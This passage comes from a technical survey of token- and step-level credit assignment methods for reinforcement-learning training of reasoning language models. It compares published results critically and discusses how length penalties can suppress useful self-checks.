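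That method also clips its weights to a range around 1 to keep extreme weights from destabilizing training. Clipping can erase the differences between combination rules. With a range from 0.5 to 1.5, the sum's weights (0, 3.2, 0.4, 0.4) and the product's weights (0, 4, 0, 0) both become 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. These clipped weights average 0.75 instead of 1, so the update shrinks unless they are rescaled.

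GRPO has its own clipping, which works on the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote the response. With a weight, the quantity to maximize at each token is

$$\min\big(\rho_t\, w_t \hat{A},\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, w_t \hat{A}\big)$$

For a token with a positive advantage and $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, the gradient disappears once the token's probability has risen by 20 percent. A weight of 4 makes the token reach this limit sooner but doesn't change the limit, so tokens with lower weights may partly catch up if the algorithm takes several steps on the same responses.

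### One update with both scores

The following pseudocode is an illustration, not a published algorithm. It measures both scores as changes in the probability of the correct answer $a^*$, adds them, and uses the sum as a weight in correct responses only.

```
for each question q in the batch:
    sample G responses o_1 ... o_G from the policy
    R_i = 1 if response i ends in the correct answer a*, else 0
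    if all R_i are equal: skip this question
    A_i = (R_i - mean(R)) / std(R)

    for each response i:
        w_i,t = 1 for every token t
        if R_i = 1:
            for each token t:
                s = p(a* | q, o_i through t) - p(a* | q, o_i before t)
                n = p(a* | q, o_i) - p(a* | q, o_i with token t replaced)
                c_t = max(s, 0) + max(n, 0)
            if mean(c) > 0:
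                w_i,t = clip(0.5 + 0.5 * c_t / mean(c), 0.5, 2)
                divide all w_i,t by their mean over the response

treat every w and A as a constant (stop-gradient)
rho_i,t = current probability of token t / its probability when sampled
objective = sum over all i and t of
            min(rho * w * A, clip(rho, 0.8, 1.2) * w * A)
            divided by a constant
change the parameters to increase the objective
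```

For the four-token response, the weights are about 0.51, 2.05, 0.72 and 0.72. Because the weight formula includes a constant 0.5, the outcome still affects the updates for tokens with a score of zero, which limits the damage when a score is wrong. For a 1,000-token response, the two scores take about 2,000 forward passes, though gradient approximations like MIST's could replace most of them. This update doesn't follow the gradient of the success rate exactly, because the necessity score keeps the suffix fixed and both that score and the rescaling depend on later text. A version that did would drop the weights and use the change in prefix value as a bonus, but it would require sampling rollouts.

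## Do these rewards make models reason more accurately?

These rewards usually make models slightly more accurate when the models are compared after the same number of updates. In most of the experiments below, token or span credit raises accuracy by one to five points over GRPO or a close variant. Few of the experiments repeat their runs with different random seeds or give the baseline the same computing time, and a large study that did both found no gain from credit based on rollouts. None of the experiments rewards sufficiency and necessity together, as the pseudocode above does, and most use only a necessity score with a fixed suffix.

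### Masking equations and sentences

CF-DAPO, the method in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, applies such a score to spans. It builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that averages over all tokens in a batch, so a token in a long response counts as much as any other. CF-DAPO uses pattern-matching rules to find up to ten spans, such as equations and sentences, in each response. It replaces one span at a time with padding tokens, which normally only fill unused space in a batch, and measures how much the log-probability of the response's final answer drops. Within each response, the span with the largest drop gets a credit weight of 4, the one with the smallest drop gets 0.5, and the others fall in between. Text outside the spans gets a weight of 1, and the final answer gets 1.5.

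The researchers trained three models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems for 500 updates, with three seeds each. As controls, they trained the same models with random credit weights between 0.5 and 4, and with inverted weights, which give the most credit to the spans that matter least. The table shows accuracy on the 1,319 test problems.

| Model | DAPO | CF-DAPO | Random weights | Inverted weights | Extra training time for CF-DAPO |
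|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 85.3% | 74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 43% |

The gains of 0.8 to 1.1 points amount to 10 to 14 test problems. Only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the final step (p = 0.002, compared with 0.11 and 0.13 for the other two). The controls are more persuasive than the gains. Inverted weights did worse than DAPO on all three models, which suggests that the order of the scores contains some information. The random weights also rule out larger updates as the explanation for the gains. CF-DAPO doesn't rescale its weights to average 1, and they average about 2.4, judging from the published distribution, so its updates could have been larger overall. But the random weights average 2.25 and brought no consistent gain.

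CF-DAPO reached DAPO's final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 updates, and the researchers argue that this can make up for its slower steps. However, DAPO was also close to its own final accuracy for most of the run. On Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy averaged 85.3 percent over training and ended at 85.6 percent. Because accuracy changed so little, a tiny advantage looks like a large saving in time.

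On code, the method made no clear difference. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, CF-DAPO was 1.1 points ahead of DAPO after 25 updates and 2.9 points behind after 250. Its best checkpoint passed 53.7 percent of tasks, compared with 54.2 percent for DAPO's. The researchers suggest that no single span is decisive because a program is correct only if many parts are correct together. They also note that their rules detect arithmetic but miss loops, conditions and function calls. Either could explain the result, but the first is a limit of necessity scores, as the earlier discussion of tokens that need each other would predict, while the second is a limit only of this span detector. It is also less clear what the score should measure for code, because a program has no short final answer after the reasoning whose probability could be computed.

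### Drops too large to be probabilities

The researchers analyzed the scores of 13,737 spans. They call a span critical if masking it lowers the log-probability of the answer by more than 500, which was true of 10.9 percent of spans. The average drop was over 200. These numbers are hard to believe, because a drop of 500 makes the answer $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$, times less likely. The answer to a grade-school problem is only a few tokens long. Each token of a three-token answer would have to become about $10^{72}$ times less likely, which is far outside the range of probabilities that language models normally assign.

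The rises are even stranger than the drops. Masking 3.5 percent of the spans raised the answer's log-probability, in one case by 633. A log-probability can't be higher than zero, so it must have been −633 or lower before the masking. But by the paper's definition, the model had just written this answer after the same reasoning, and models rarely write text to which they assign such a low probability. An answer span longer than the paper describes might explain some of the drops, but probably not this rise. The scores may be on another scale, or the software may have read the probabilities at the wrong positions. Misread positions would be harmful, but a wrong scale would not, because CF-DAPO only uses where each span's score falls between the smallest and largest in the response.

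Even if the numbers are right, they may largely measure how much padding tokens disrupt the model, since models are never pretrained on text with padding tokens in the middle, as the researchers acknowledge. Longer spans also got higher scores (a correlation of 0.56), as one would expect if the disruption grows with the number of padding tokens.

In one published example, the problem asks how many of 36 dishes someone who avoids mango can eat. The calculation "1/6 × 36 = 6" has the highest score, 806, which makes sense because the problem doesn't state the 6. The last calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, has the lowest, 102, probably because the next sentence repeats the 28. But the opening line about breaking the problem down step by step scores 387. Under CF-DAPO's rule, this filler gets a training weight of about 1.9, while the calculation that produces the answer gets 0.5.

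The scores do seem to pick out arithmetic. Chains of equations appeared in 28.3 percent of critical spans and 2.5 percent of unimportant ones. Giving extra credit to equations might therefore work as well, without any masking. Similarly, Ruan and colleagues found that for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, training on numbers alone gave much of the benefit of their causal selection.

### Scoring every token

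OAR, the method that Li and colleagues developed, scores single tokens instead of spans. It comes in two versions. OAR-P replaces each token in turn with a padding token and measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the answer before and after:

$$I_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,P(\cdot \mid q, o)\;\big\|\;P(\cdot \mid q, o \text{ with token } t \text{ masked})\,\big]$$

OAR-G avoids the separate forward passes. It adds a little random noise to the embeddings of all the reasoning tokens at once and measures how much the predictions for the answer change. Each token's score is the gradient of that change with respect to its embedding. Both methods score necessity with the suffix held fixed, and neither shows whether a token helped or hurt. OAR then gives less credit to low-scoring tokens and more to high-scoring ones, and rescales the weights to average 1.

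Before relying on the scores, Li and colleagues checked them against a test that regenerates the suffix. In correct traces, they replaced a token with the model's second choice, let the model finish greedily, and recorded whether the answer became wrong. Over 500 traces, both versions of OAR ranked these decisive tokens higher than entropy did, and OAR-P did best. This is reassuring, since a fixed suffix could easily have hidden a token's effect on the later text. But the test may favor OAR. Like Ruan and colleagues' substitution test, it is probably biased toward numbers, so any score that favors numbers over uncertain tokens would do well.

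The researchers trained three models on competition problems, with eight responses per question. Their published averages combine the single-attempt success rate with the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. The table averages only the single-attempt results, over three benchmarks for the smallest model and five for the others.

| Model | GRPO | Random weights | Entropy bonus | OAR-G | OAR-P |
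|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 47.8% | 47.8% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 49.6% | 51.1% | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 56.8% | 57.8% | 58.0% |

OAR-P scores about two points higher than GRPO on each model. The entropy bonus, which involves no intervention, achieves 40 to 60 percent of that gain. KTAE, which corrects the advantages using the statistical association between tokens and correct answers, averaged 57.7 percent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.3 points below OAR-P. We can therefore credit the causal test with about one point or less, and the results table does not report the variation between runs, which would show whether a one-point difference is meaningful.

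The rule that turns scores into weights mattered far more than the choice of score. With the same gradient scores on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.1 percent with a threshold of 0.3, which boosts most tokens, and 74.2 percent with a threshold of 0.7, below GRPO's 75.8. Only reducing the credit of weak tokens gave 70.1 percent, while only boosting strong tokens made training unstable and gave 61.3 percent. Using a causal score can therefore lower accuracy even when the score is informative, and comparing two scores is of little use unless the weighting rule is tuned for each.

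The update phase took 1.4 times as long with OAR-G as with GRPO. With OAR-P, it took 4.2 times as long when the masked copies were processed in parallel, and 18.7 times as long when they were processed one by one. These figures exclude the time spent generating responses. If updates take half of GRPO's total training time, OAR-G lengthens training by 20 percent and parallel OAR-P by 160 percent. The two methods differ in accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

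### Less credit for sensitive tokens

Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR) gives *less* credit to sensitive tokens, which seems to contradict all of the above, but the sensitivity in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* is not a necessity score. OAR changes a token and measures the effect on the answer, whereas CSCR leaves the trace unchanged, adds a prompt stating how the attempt turned out, and measures the effect on each token's probability. It does this with two prompts, one calling the response a brilliant solution with a correct answer and the other calling it a terrible solution with a wrong answer. A token's sensitivity is the larger of the two changes in its log-probability.

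In theory, the two kinds of measurement are closely related. Suppose a token raises the prefix value from 0.5 to 0.8. By Bayes' theorem, that token is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common among successful traces as among all traces from that point, and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as common among failed ones:

$$\frac{p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}, \text{correct})}{p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})} = \frac{V(q, o_{\le t})}{V(q, o_{<t})}, \qquad \frac{p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}, \text{wrong})}{p(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})} = \frac{1 - V(q, o_{\le t})}{1 - V(q, o_{<t})}$$

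If a model could take the outcome into account, the praise and the criticism would therefore always move a token's probability in opposite directions. But in the 400 traces the researchers measured, 91 to 96 percent of the tokens that changed noticeably under both prompts moved in the same direction. The most affected tokens were words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly moved. Three other pairs of prompts, including one that simply affirmed or denied the correct answer, led to the same conclusions.

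CSCR's sensitivity therefore mostly reflects how a model's choice of connecting words changes when something unusual precedes the text. This doesn't conflict with rewarding necessity, and in practice CSCR, like CF-DAPO, moves credit from connecting words toward calculations.

The finding is a bigger problem for methods that use a prompt containing the answer to estimate the change in prefix value, as Liu and colleagues do with their velocities. The researchers tested a crude version of this by giving the model the correct answer and reversing the sign of a token's advantage where the change in its probability did not match the outcome. This affected only 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens, yet training collapsed within about 30 updates, and the models began repeating words such as "the" and "but".

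The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with CSCR for 300 updates. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 percent accuracy on five competition benchmarks, compared with 49.0 percent with GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 71.2 percent with GRPO. These gains are large given how little CSCR changes the token weights. It lowers a token's weight by at most 20 percent before rescaling, and only 15 to 18 percent of the tokens in the measured traces were sensitive enough to have their weights lowered. Rescaling therefore raises the other tokens' weights by less than 4 percent.

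Another result makes the explanation doubtful. Raising the weight of the sensitive tokens by up to 20 percent also did better than GRPO, though not as well as lowering it. If connecting words were merely noise, giving them more credit should have hurt performance. Training collapsed when their weight was lowered by up to 50 or 100 percent, so the text evidently stays coherent only if these words get some credit. Repeating GRPO and both mild versions with several seeds would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

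*CoRT* also compares a token's probability with and without extra information, but its extra information is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the response. It uses the difference as a proxy for how much each token depends on the criteria, and redistributes the advantage accordingly. Across several models and instruction-following benchmarks, this scored 4.4 points higher on average than GRPO with the same rewards. Unlike a statement that the solution is excellent, a rubric lists specific requirements, such as a format or a topic to cover, so it is plausible that the model's probabilities show which words meet them.

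### Rewarding steps that resist noise

GC²PO, the method in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, comes closer to a real conflict with necessity, because it rewards a step if the answer stays the same under a disturbance. The model marks its reasoning steps with tags. At the end of each step, the software takes the hidden state $u$ of the last token, adds random noise to get $\tilde{u}$, and compares the answers the model would predict from each. The step's reward is

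$$R_{\text{step}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p(\cdot \mid u) - p(\cdot \mid \tilde{u})\rVert^2}{\tau}\right)\right] + 0.9\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\tilde{u}\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\right]$$

where $\tau$ sets how strictly the first term treats small changes. That term is highest when the noise leaves the predicted answer unchanged. The idea is that sound reasoning survives small disturbances while a lucky guess does not.

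A reasoning step can be both necessary and resistant to noise. If a step states that 12 × 3 = 36, removing it may leave the model without the subtotal, but a little noise shouldn't change the 36 to another number. However, stability doesn't identify useful steps, because uninformative phrases and confident mistakes can also be stable. After "Let me work this out", for example, the model's prediction is spread over many answers and remains just as spread out with a little noise.

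The second term is meant to exclude such empty steps, but it can't do so with the noise that the paper describes. The noise has the same size in every one of the $d$ dimensions of $u$, with variance $\alpha^2 \lVert u\rVert^2/d$ in each. On average it therefore adds $\alpha^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ to the squared length, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\tilde{u}\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\right] = 1 + \alpha^2$$

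for every step, whatever it says. The term works as a fixed payment per step.

With the paper's settings, a perfectly stable step adds about 0.8 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.52 to a response's total reward, so ten such steps add 15.2, while a correct answer adds only 1. The method then averages over the tokens, apart from a few extreme values. A correct response with ten such steps and 1,000 tokens would score about 0.016, and a wrong one with ten such steps and 500 tokens about 0.030. Training on these scores would favor short responses over correct ones. Since the models did become more accurate, the code probably differs from the printed formulas.

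GC²PO averaged 63.9 percent across six mathematics benchmarks on DeepScaleR-1.5B, compared with 60.7 percent for GRPO. On the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, GC²PO averaged 55.9 percent against GRPO's 52.4 at 1.5 billion parameters, and 71.8 against 69.6 at 7 billion. Training with GC²PO took 1.2 times as many GPU-hours as training with GRPO.

GC²PO conflicts with OAR-G more than with the idea of necessity. Both methods add random noise to the model's internal numbers and measure how much its prediction of the answer changes. OAR-G gives more credit to tokens where the prediction is sensitive to the noise, while GC²PO rewards steps where it isn't. They do add the noise in different places, OAR-G to the input tokens with the whole trace in view and GC²PO to the end of a step. Still, both did better than GRPO, OAR-G by 1.4 to 1.8 points and GC²PO by 2.2 to 3.5, so gains of this size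 are weak evidence that the theory behind a score is right.

### Credit for the forks in a trace

The largest gains come from a method that runs no interventions during training. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, started from the variance of the success rate over the tokens that the policy might write next, which they call the forking value:

$$\nu_t = \text{Var}_{x \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q,\, o_{<t})}\big[V(q, o_{<t}, x)\big]$$

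Suppose two tokens are equally likely and lead to success rates of 0.8 and 0.4. The average success rate is 0.6 and the forking value is 0.04. If both tokens led to a success rate of 0.6, the forking value would be zero, no matter how uncertain the model was about which one to write.

The forking value is also the average squared advantage at that position. It measures how much the choice of token matters there, but not whether the model chose well. It can still guide credit, because good choices are more common in correct responses. In the example, the better token appears in two thirds of the correct responses and has an advantage of +0.2, while the worse one appears in the other third and has an advantage of −0.2. The average advantage is 0.067 in correct responses, which equals $\nu_t / V$, and −0.1 in wrong responses, which equals $-\nu_t/(1-V)$. These averages are the best estimates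 of a token's advantage given only its position and the response's outcome, and their magnitudes grow with the forking value.

Measuring forking values takes rollouts, so Zhao and colleagues did it once, before training, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. In correct responses, half of the total forking value lay in the tenth of positions where the model was most uncertain. They then ranked the tokens in each response from highest to lowest entropy and weighted them by rank. The weight halves with every tenth of the ranking in correct responses, down to a minimum of 0.1, and falls more slowly in wrong ones, with no minimum. Computing these weights takes no extra forward passes. The table gives averages over three seeds.

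| Benchmark | DAPO | CreditFilter |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1% | 32.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 25.8% |

DAPO's scores on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across seeds, so the median gap of about 5 points is a better guide there than the average of 7.7. With random ranks instead of entropy ranks, CreditFilter's first seed ended only 1 to 4 points above DAPO, and with reversed ranks it did much worse than DAPO. The weights don't explain the whole gain. CreditFilter also reduces the credit for correct answers to questions that the model already solves most of the time, and without this reduction it did 4 points worse than DAPO on MATH-500 and 6 points better on AIME 2024. The trained models also write longer responses, so CreditFilter processed 2.1 times as many training tokens as DAPO, but it still led at equal numbers of tokens.

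CreditFilter and the masking methods favor different tokens. Masking with a fixed suffix favors calculations, which the model often writes with near certainty, while CreditFilter gives near-certain tokens the least credit. Bogdan and colleagues found the same split between planning and calculation. Nobody has compared the two approaches with the same model, data and weighting rule. One reason to prefer CreditFilter's choice is that near-certain tokens have an advantage close to zero in the policy gradient.

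### When every method gets the same compute

All the gains so far, except in CreditFilter's extra check, come from comparing models after the same number of updates. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, from November 2026, tests what happens when the baseline gets the same number of generated tokens or the same training time. It covers 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each set of runs, and used up to 60 seeds.

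Their main example of finer credit is a sufficiency score for segments, which they call a Monte Carlo reward. They cut each response at five fixed positions, sample four continuations from each cut, and credit each of the six segments with the change in success rate across it. They tested this reward on the competition problems of the MATH dataset with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. As the theory predicts, the model was 1.5 points more accurate than with plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But GRPO was more accurate when the comparison counted the tokens generated for the continuations. These made up 91 percent of the generated tokens and left the Monte Carlo reward with less than a tenth as many updates as GRPO.

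The table shows accuracy relative to GRPO, in percentage points.

| Source of the credit | Equal generated tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, predicted value as baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

GRPO's lead is smaller at equal training time than at equal token count, because it processes fewer tokens in the same time. Training with four continuations used up the token budget in 0.14 hours, while GRPO took 0.43 hours. Continuations are quick to generate in large batches, and the model never trains on them.

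The randomness of the continuations accounted for only 4 percent of the average squared size of the update, so noise in the scores was not the main problem. This confirms that training can manage with far fewer rollouts than it takes to measure a single token's effect. However, even one continuation per cut took too much compute. In another set of runs with longer responses, four variants trained for as long as GRPO had, and all finished behind it. The version with four continuations per cut finished 3.3 points behind, and the version with one finished 1.1 points behind, a gap that could be chance. A version modeled on VinePPO was also 1.1 points behind, and one that also trained on the continuations was 5.2 points behind.

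These tests favor GRPO in some respects. The main comparison limited responses to 380 tokens, which the untrained model exceeded in 73 percent of its attempts. Part of the early progress must therefore have come from learning to finish in time, which benefits from many quick updates and doesn't require fine-grained credit. With twice the limit, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points. VinePPO's developers, who used nine rollouts at every reasoning step, reported better results than GRPO, and the researchers describe their version as an adaptation, not a reproduction. However, the deficit at equal tokens recurred on three Qwen3 models, at 8 to 10 points.

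### Do methods without rollouts escape the problem?

The study tests credit from sampled continuations and from a critic, but not from masking, gradient attribution or answer likelihood, so its results don't directly apply to CF-DAPO, OAR, GRPO-VPS or P2T. These four methods generate no extra text, so at equal numbers of generated tokens they would make as many updates as GRPO, and the 14-point loss would disappear.

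These rewards still take time to compute. The closest comparison in the study is the critic, which also scores tokens without generating any. It predicts the prefix value from the model's hidden states with a simple regression, which added 23 to 24 percent to the training time. At equal training time, this turned a tie or a lead of 0.7 points into a deficit of about a point. CF-DAPO adds 32 to 74 percent, so DAPO could have made about 660 to 870 updates in the time CF-DAPO took to make 500. The CF-DAPO paper states that the method still matches or beats DAPO at equal time. This is plausible on problems where DAPO has stopped improving, as it nearly had on grade-school arithmetic, but less so on harder problems where more updates would help.

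Sampling fewer responses can offset the added training time. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) samples one response per question instead of a group of eight. It uses a running record of past rewards as the baseline and weights each token's credit by the difference between the token's probabilities with and without hindsight. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 updates, training was 1.2 times as fast as GRPO on mathematics, 1.5 times as fast on code and 2.3 times as fast on household tasks. Accuracy was higher than GRPO's on mathematics and lower on the other two. The speedup comes from sampling fewer responses, and CSCR's results give some reason to doubt that hindsight identifies the tokens that matter.

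A gain of one or two points is also weak evidence unless the baseline has been tuned. In the equal-compute study, doubling GRPO's learning rate raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model by 1.9 points, as much as OAR gained from its causal scores. It lowered the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about three points, so no single learning rate gives a fair baseline for every model. Choosing questions that the model was predicted to get right about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the smaller model and 0.8 on the larger at equal tokens, and by 1.0 and 0.5 at equal time. Most of that gain also disappeared when GRPO had a better learning rate.

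Credit weights can act like a change in the learning rate even when they don't enlarge the parameter update. Zhao and colleagues took three checkpoints from a CreditFilter run and trained each for five more updates, once with the credit weights and once without. The model's parameters moved no further with the credit weights, but its predictions changed 1.4 to 2.3 times as much. A method that concentrates credit on a few tokens may therefore learn faster partly because each update changes the model's predictions more, and a baseline with a higher learning rate might learn just as fast. Random weights are a poor control for this effect because they spread the extra credit over tokens whose probabilities can hardly change. Comparing each method with a retuned GRPO at equal training time would test this explanation directly.

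## Can they remove redundant reasoning without removing useful checks?

Even if token-level credit adds little accuracy, it might still make reasoning shorter. Reasoning models often keep writing after they have found the answer. The usual remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount per token from the reward of each correct response. Suppose four responses to a question are all correct, with lengths of 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens. Their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token gets the advantage of its whole response, so the calculation that produced the answer gets −1.34 in the longest response, while any filler in the shortest gets +1.34. A smaller penalty per token gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

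A necessity score seems well suited to finding redundant reasoning, but it can also penalize useful checks. The penalty can be limited to tokens whose removal doesn't change the answer. Yu and colleagues used the same idea offline to prune steps from correct traces. Removing a check that confirms a correct result doesn't change the answer either, even though the same kind of check would have corrected the answer if the result had been wrong.

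### A check that rescues one answer in ten

Suppose a model's draft solution is right nine times in ten. The model then uses 50 tokens to check the draft, and the check catches every error.

| Traces out of ten | Draft | Answer without the check | Answer with the check | Necessity of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | right | right | right | 0 |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 |

The check raises accuracy by 0.1 on average over the ten traces. Checking corrects one answer per 500 tokens, which is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than those tokens.

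Comparing only correct traces hides this benefit. If the model skips the check in ten traces, nine end correctly. If we discard the failed trace, the other nine are as accurate as the checked traces and 50 tokens shorter, so the check appears to be worth nothing. It also appears worthless if we remove it from any trace whose draft was already correct. A method that scores correct traces individually will include the trace that the check rescued, since it also ends correctly, but the check scores zero in the other nine.

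A score of zero for an unneeded check is harmless by itself, because the check gets no credit in nine traces and positive credit in the tenth. Replacing the zero with a penalty can do harm. If each unneeded check gets $-\delta$ and the one that rescues an answer gets +1, the average credit is $0.1 - 0.9\delta$, which is negative once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.11. The model then learns to stop checking, unless it can tell which drafts are doubtful. If it can, the penalty may teach it to check only those drafts, which would be ideal.

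### Penalizing everything after the first correct answer

The simplest rule is to treat all reasoning after the first correct answer as redundant. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) use this rule in DECS, the method introduced in *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling*. They fine-tuned a small judge model to decide whether each chunk of a trace contains the known answer, which is given to the judge. They call the text up to and including the first such chunk the "necessary reasoning prefix". Despite the name, this is closer to a sufficiency test, since it finds the shortest prefix that already gives the answer, and it does so without any intervention.

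In a correct response, tokens in this prefix and in the final answer get a reward of 1.1. Reasoning tokens after the prefix get between 0.9 and 1.0, with lower rewards in longer responses. All tokens in wrong responses get 0. Each token's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rewards at the same position in the group's other responses.

The judge checks for the answer without requiring a justification, so if a trace opens with "It's probably 32. Let me check," and 32 is right, all the working after the guess counts as redundant.

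The strength of the penalty depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct and, at some position, only one is still reasoning past its answer. That token gets an advantage of about −3.9 by the printed formula. If one of the other responses is wrong, the redundant token gets only about −0.3, while tokens in the wrong response get about −3.8. If three are wrong, even redundant tokens in correct responses get positive credit. The penalty therefore mostly affects questions that the model nearly always gets right, and if skipping checks leads to more wrong answers, the outcome reward discourages skipping them. In the example above, though, every checked trace is correct because of the checks, so the checks would get the full penalty at first.

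As another safeguard, Jiang and colleagues limit the share of easy questions in each batch and raise it only as redundancy falls, so that training doesn't suppress words like "wait" too strongly. After training, more than 90 percent of the reasoning in correct traces came before or at the first correct answer at every difficulty level they tested.

### Spreading the penalty by importance

A length penalty can also be spread unevenly over the whole trace. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with a method called SWAP, which measures importance by likelihood. It cuts a trace into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each step $k$, reads off $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token of the correct answer. If a correct response is longer than the median correct response in its group, it gets a total penalty $P$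 equal to the excess length divided by the median. Each step then gets the reward

$$r_k = \max\big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\big) - P\,w_k, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-(\ell_k - \ell_{k-1})/\tau}$$

where the weights $w_k$ sum to 1 and $\tau$ controls how unevenly they spread the penalty.

Suppose a response is 50 percent too long and its three steps raise the log-probability of the answer by 1, 0 and 0. With $\tau = 1$, their penalties are about 0.08, 0.21 and 0.21. A check that confirms a correct result is penalized like the last two steps, because the answer was already likely before the check.

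A check that repairs an error scores better. If the error lowers $\ell$ from −1 to −5 and the check raises it to −0.9, the rise of 4.1 protects the check from nearly all of the penalty. Its reward is only 0.1, because the first term counts improvement over the best earlier value, −1. This keeps a model from earning extra reward by making a mistake and correcting it. But a 50-token check takes up only a seventh of a step, so its score depends largely on the text around it.

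SWAP shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on six benchmarks from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens and raised its accuracy from 42.3 to 46.5 percent. SWAP weights its length penalty by each step's importance. When the penalty was spread evenly over the steps instead, accuracy was 46.3 percent and responses averaged 5,499 tokens, so the weighting shortened responses by about a fifth without lowering accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain came from the rewards for progress, which raised accuracy to 45.7 percent without any length penalty.

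*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* also measures importance by likelihood, but it uses the probability of each written token rather than that of the answer. Its method, TokenProbe, standardizes the log-probabilities within each response, then labels tokens in the short windows with the highest totals "core" and the rest "redundant". One version gives core tokens in correct responses a bonus and penalizes redundant ones when the response exceeds a length budget, which tightens during training. The other leaves the advantages unchanged and adds a separate term that makes redundant tokens less likely in responses over the budget.

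The paper tested whether confident tokens matter by deleting them, though confidence is not the same as sufficiency or necessity. Deleting the most confident fifth of the tokens from a 4-billion-parameter model's traces, and regenerating only the answer, reduced correctness on MATH problems by 2.6 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for random tokens and 0.8 percent for the least confident ones. Confident tokens therefore matter more on average. But a model may well be least confident when it notices a mistake, so removing its least confident tokens could remove useful checks.

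For Qwen3-8B, the bonus version reduced the average response from 6,252 to 2,313 tokens and raised accuracy from 61.9 to 68.3 percent. Part of that gain may come from finishing more responses before the tests' 8,192-token cutoff, since the model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME 2025 before training. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, both versions lowered accuracy from 59.6 to about 56 percent.

The budget can also become too tight. In two runs, training was stable for several hundred updates, but then the models began repeating themselves until they reached the length limit, and accuracy fell to zero.

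### Giving less credit instead of a penalty

RECAP, the method in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives redundant steps less credit without penalizing them. It uses another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to mark which earlier steps each step relies on and label each link as support, context or restatement. This model doesn't see the correct answer. RECAP gives the final answer a responsibility of 1 and divides it among the steps the answer relies on. It then divides each step's responsibility among earlier steps in the same way, with more going along support links than context links and none along restatements. Finally, it multiplies each step's responsibility by a factor based on how the step changed the likelihood of the correct answer.

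The normalized product, $w_i$, adjusts the response's advantage for every token in step $i$:

$$A_i = (0.7 + 0.3\,w_i)\,\hat{A}$$

Suppose a response calculates 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 − 4 = 32, and then checks the result by working backward. The answer relies on the subtraction, which relies on the product. The check relies on both, but nothing relies on the check, so the responsibilities are 1, 1 and 0. If the steps are equally long and we leave out the likelihood factor, the weights are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. With an advantage of +1, the two calculations get 1.15 each and the check gets 0.7. If the check had found an error and produced a new result, the answer would have relied on that result, and the check would have received some responsibility too.

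The check in this example still gets positive credit, but the model can learn to skip it because ending the response has a larger weight. At a prefix that usually leads to a correct answer, the model learns to prefer the choice with the larger weight, as in the earlier example with "So" and "Thus".

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the links matter by shuffling the responsibilities within each response or replacing them with random ones. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B over four benchmarks, weighted by number of problems. The GRPO row combines the published results for each benchmark.

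| Credit | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.0% | 466 |
| RECAP | 81.9% | 352 |
| Likelihood only | 78.3% | 459 |
| Shuffled responsibility | 79.1% | 340 |
| Random responsibility | 78.5% | 343 |

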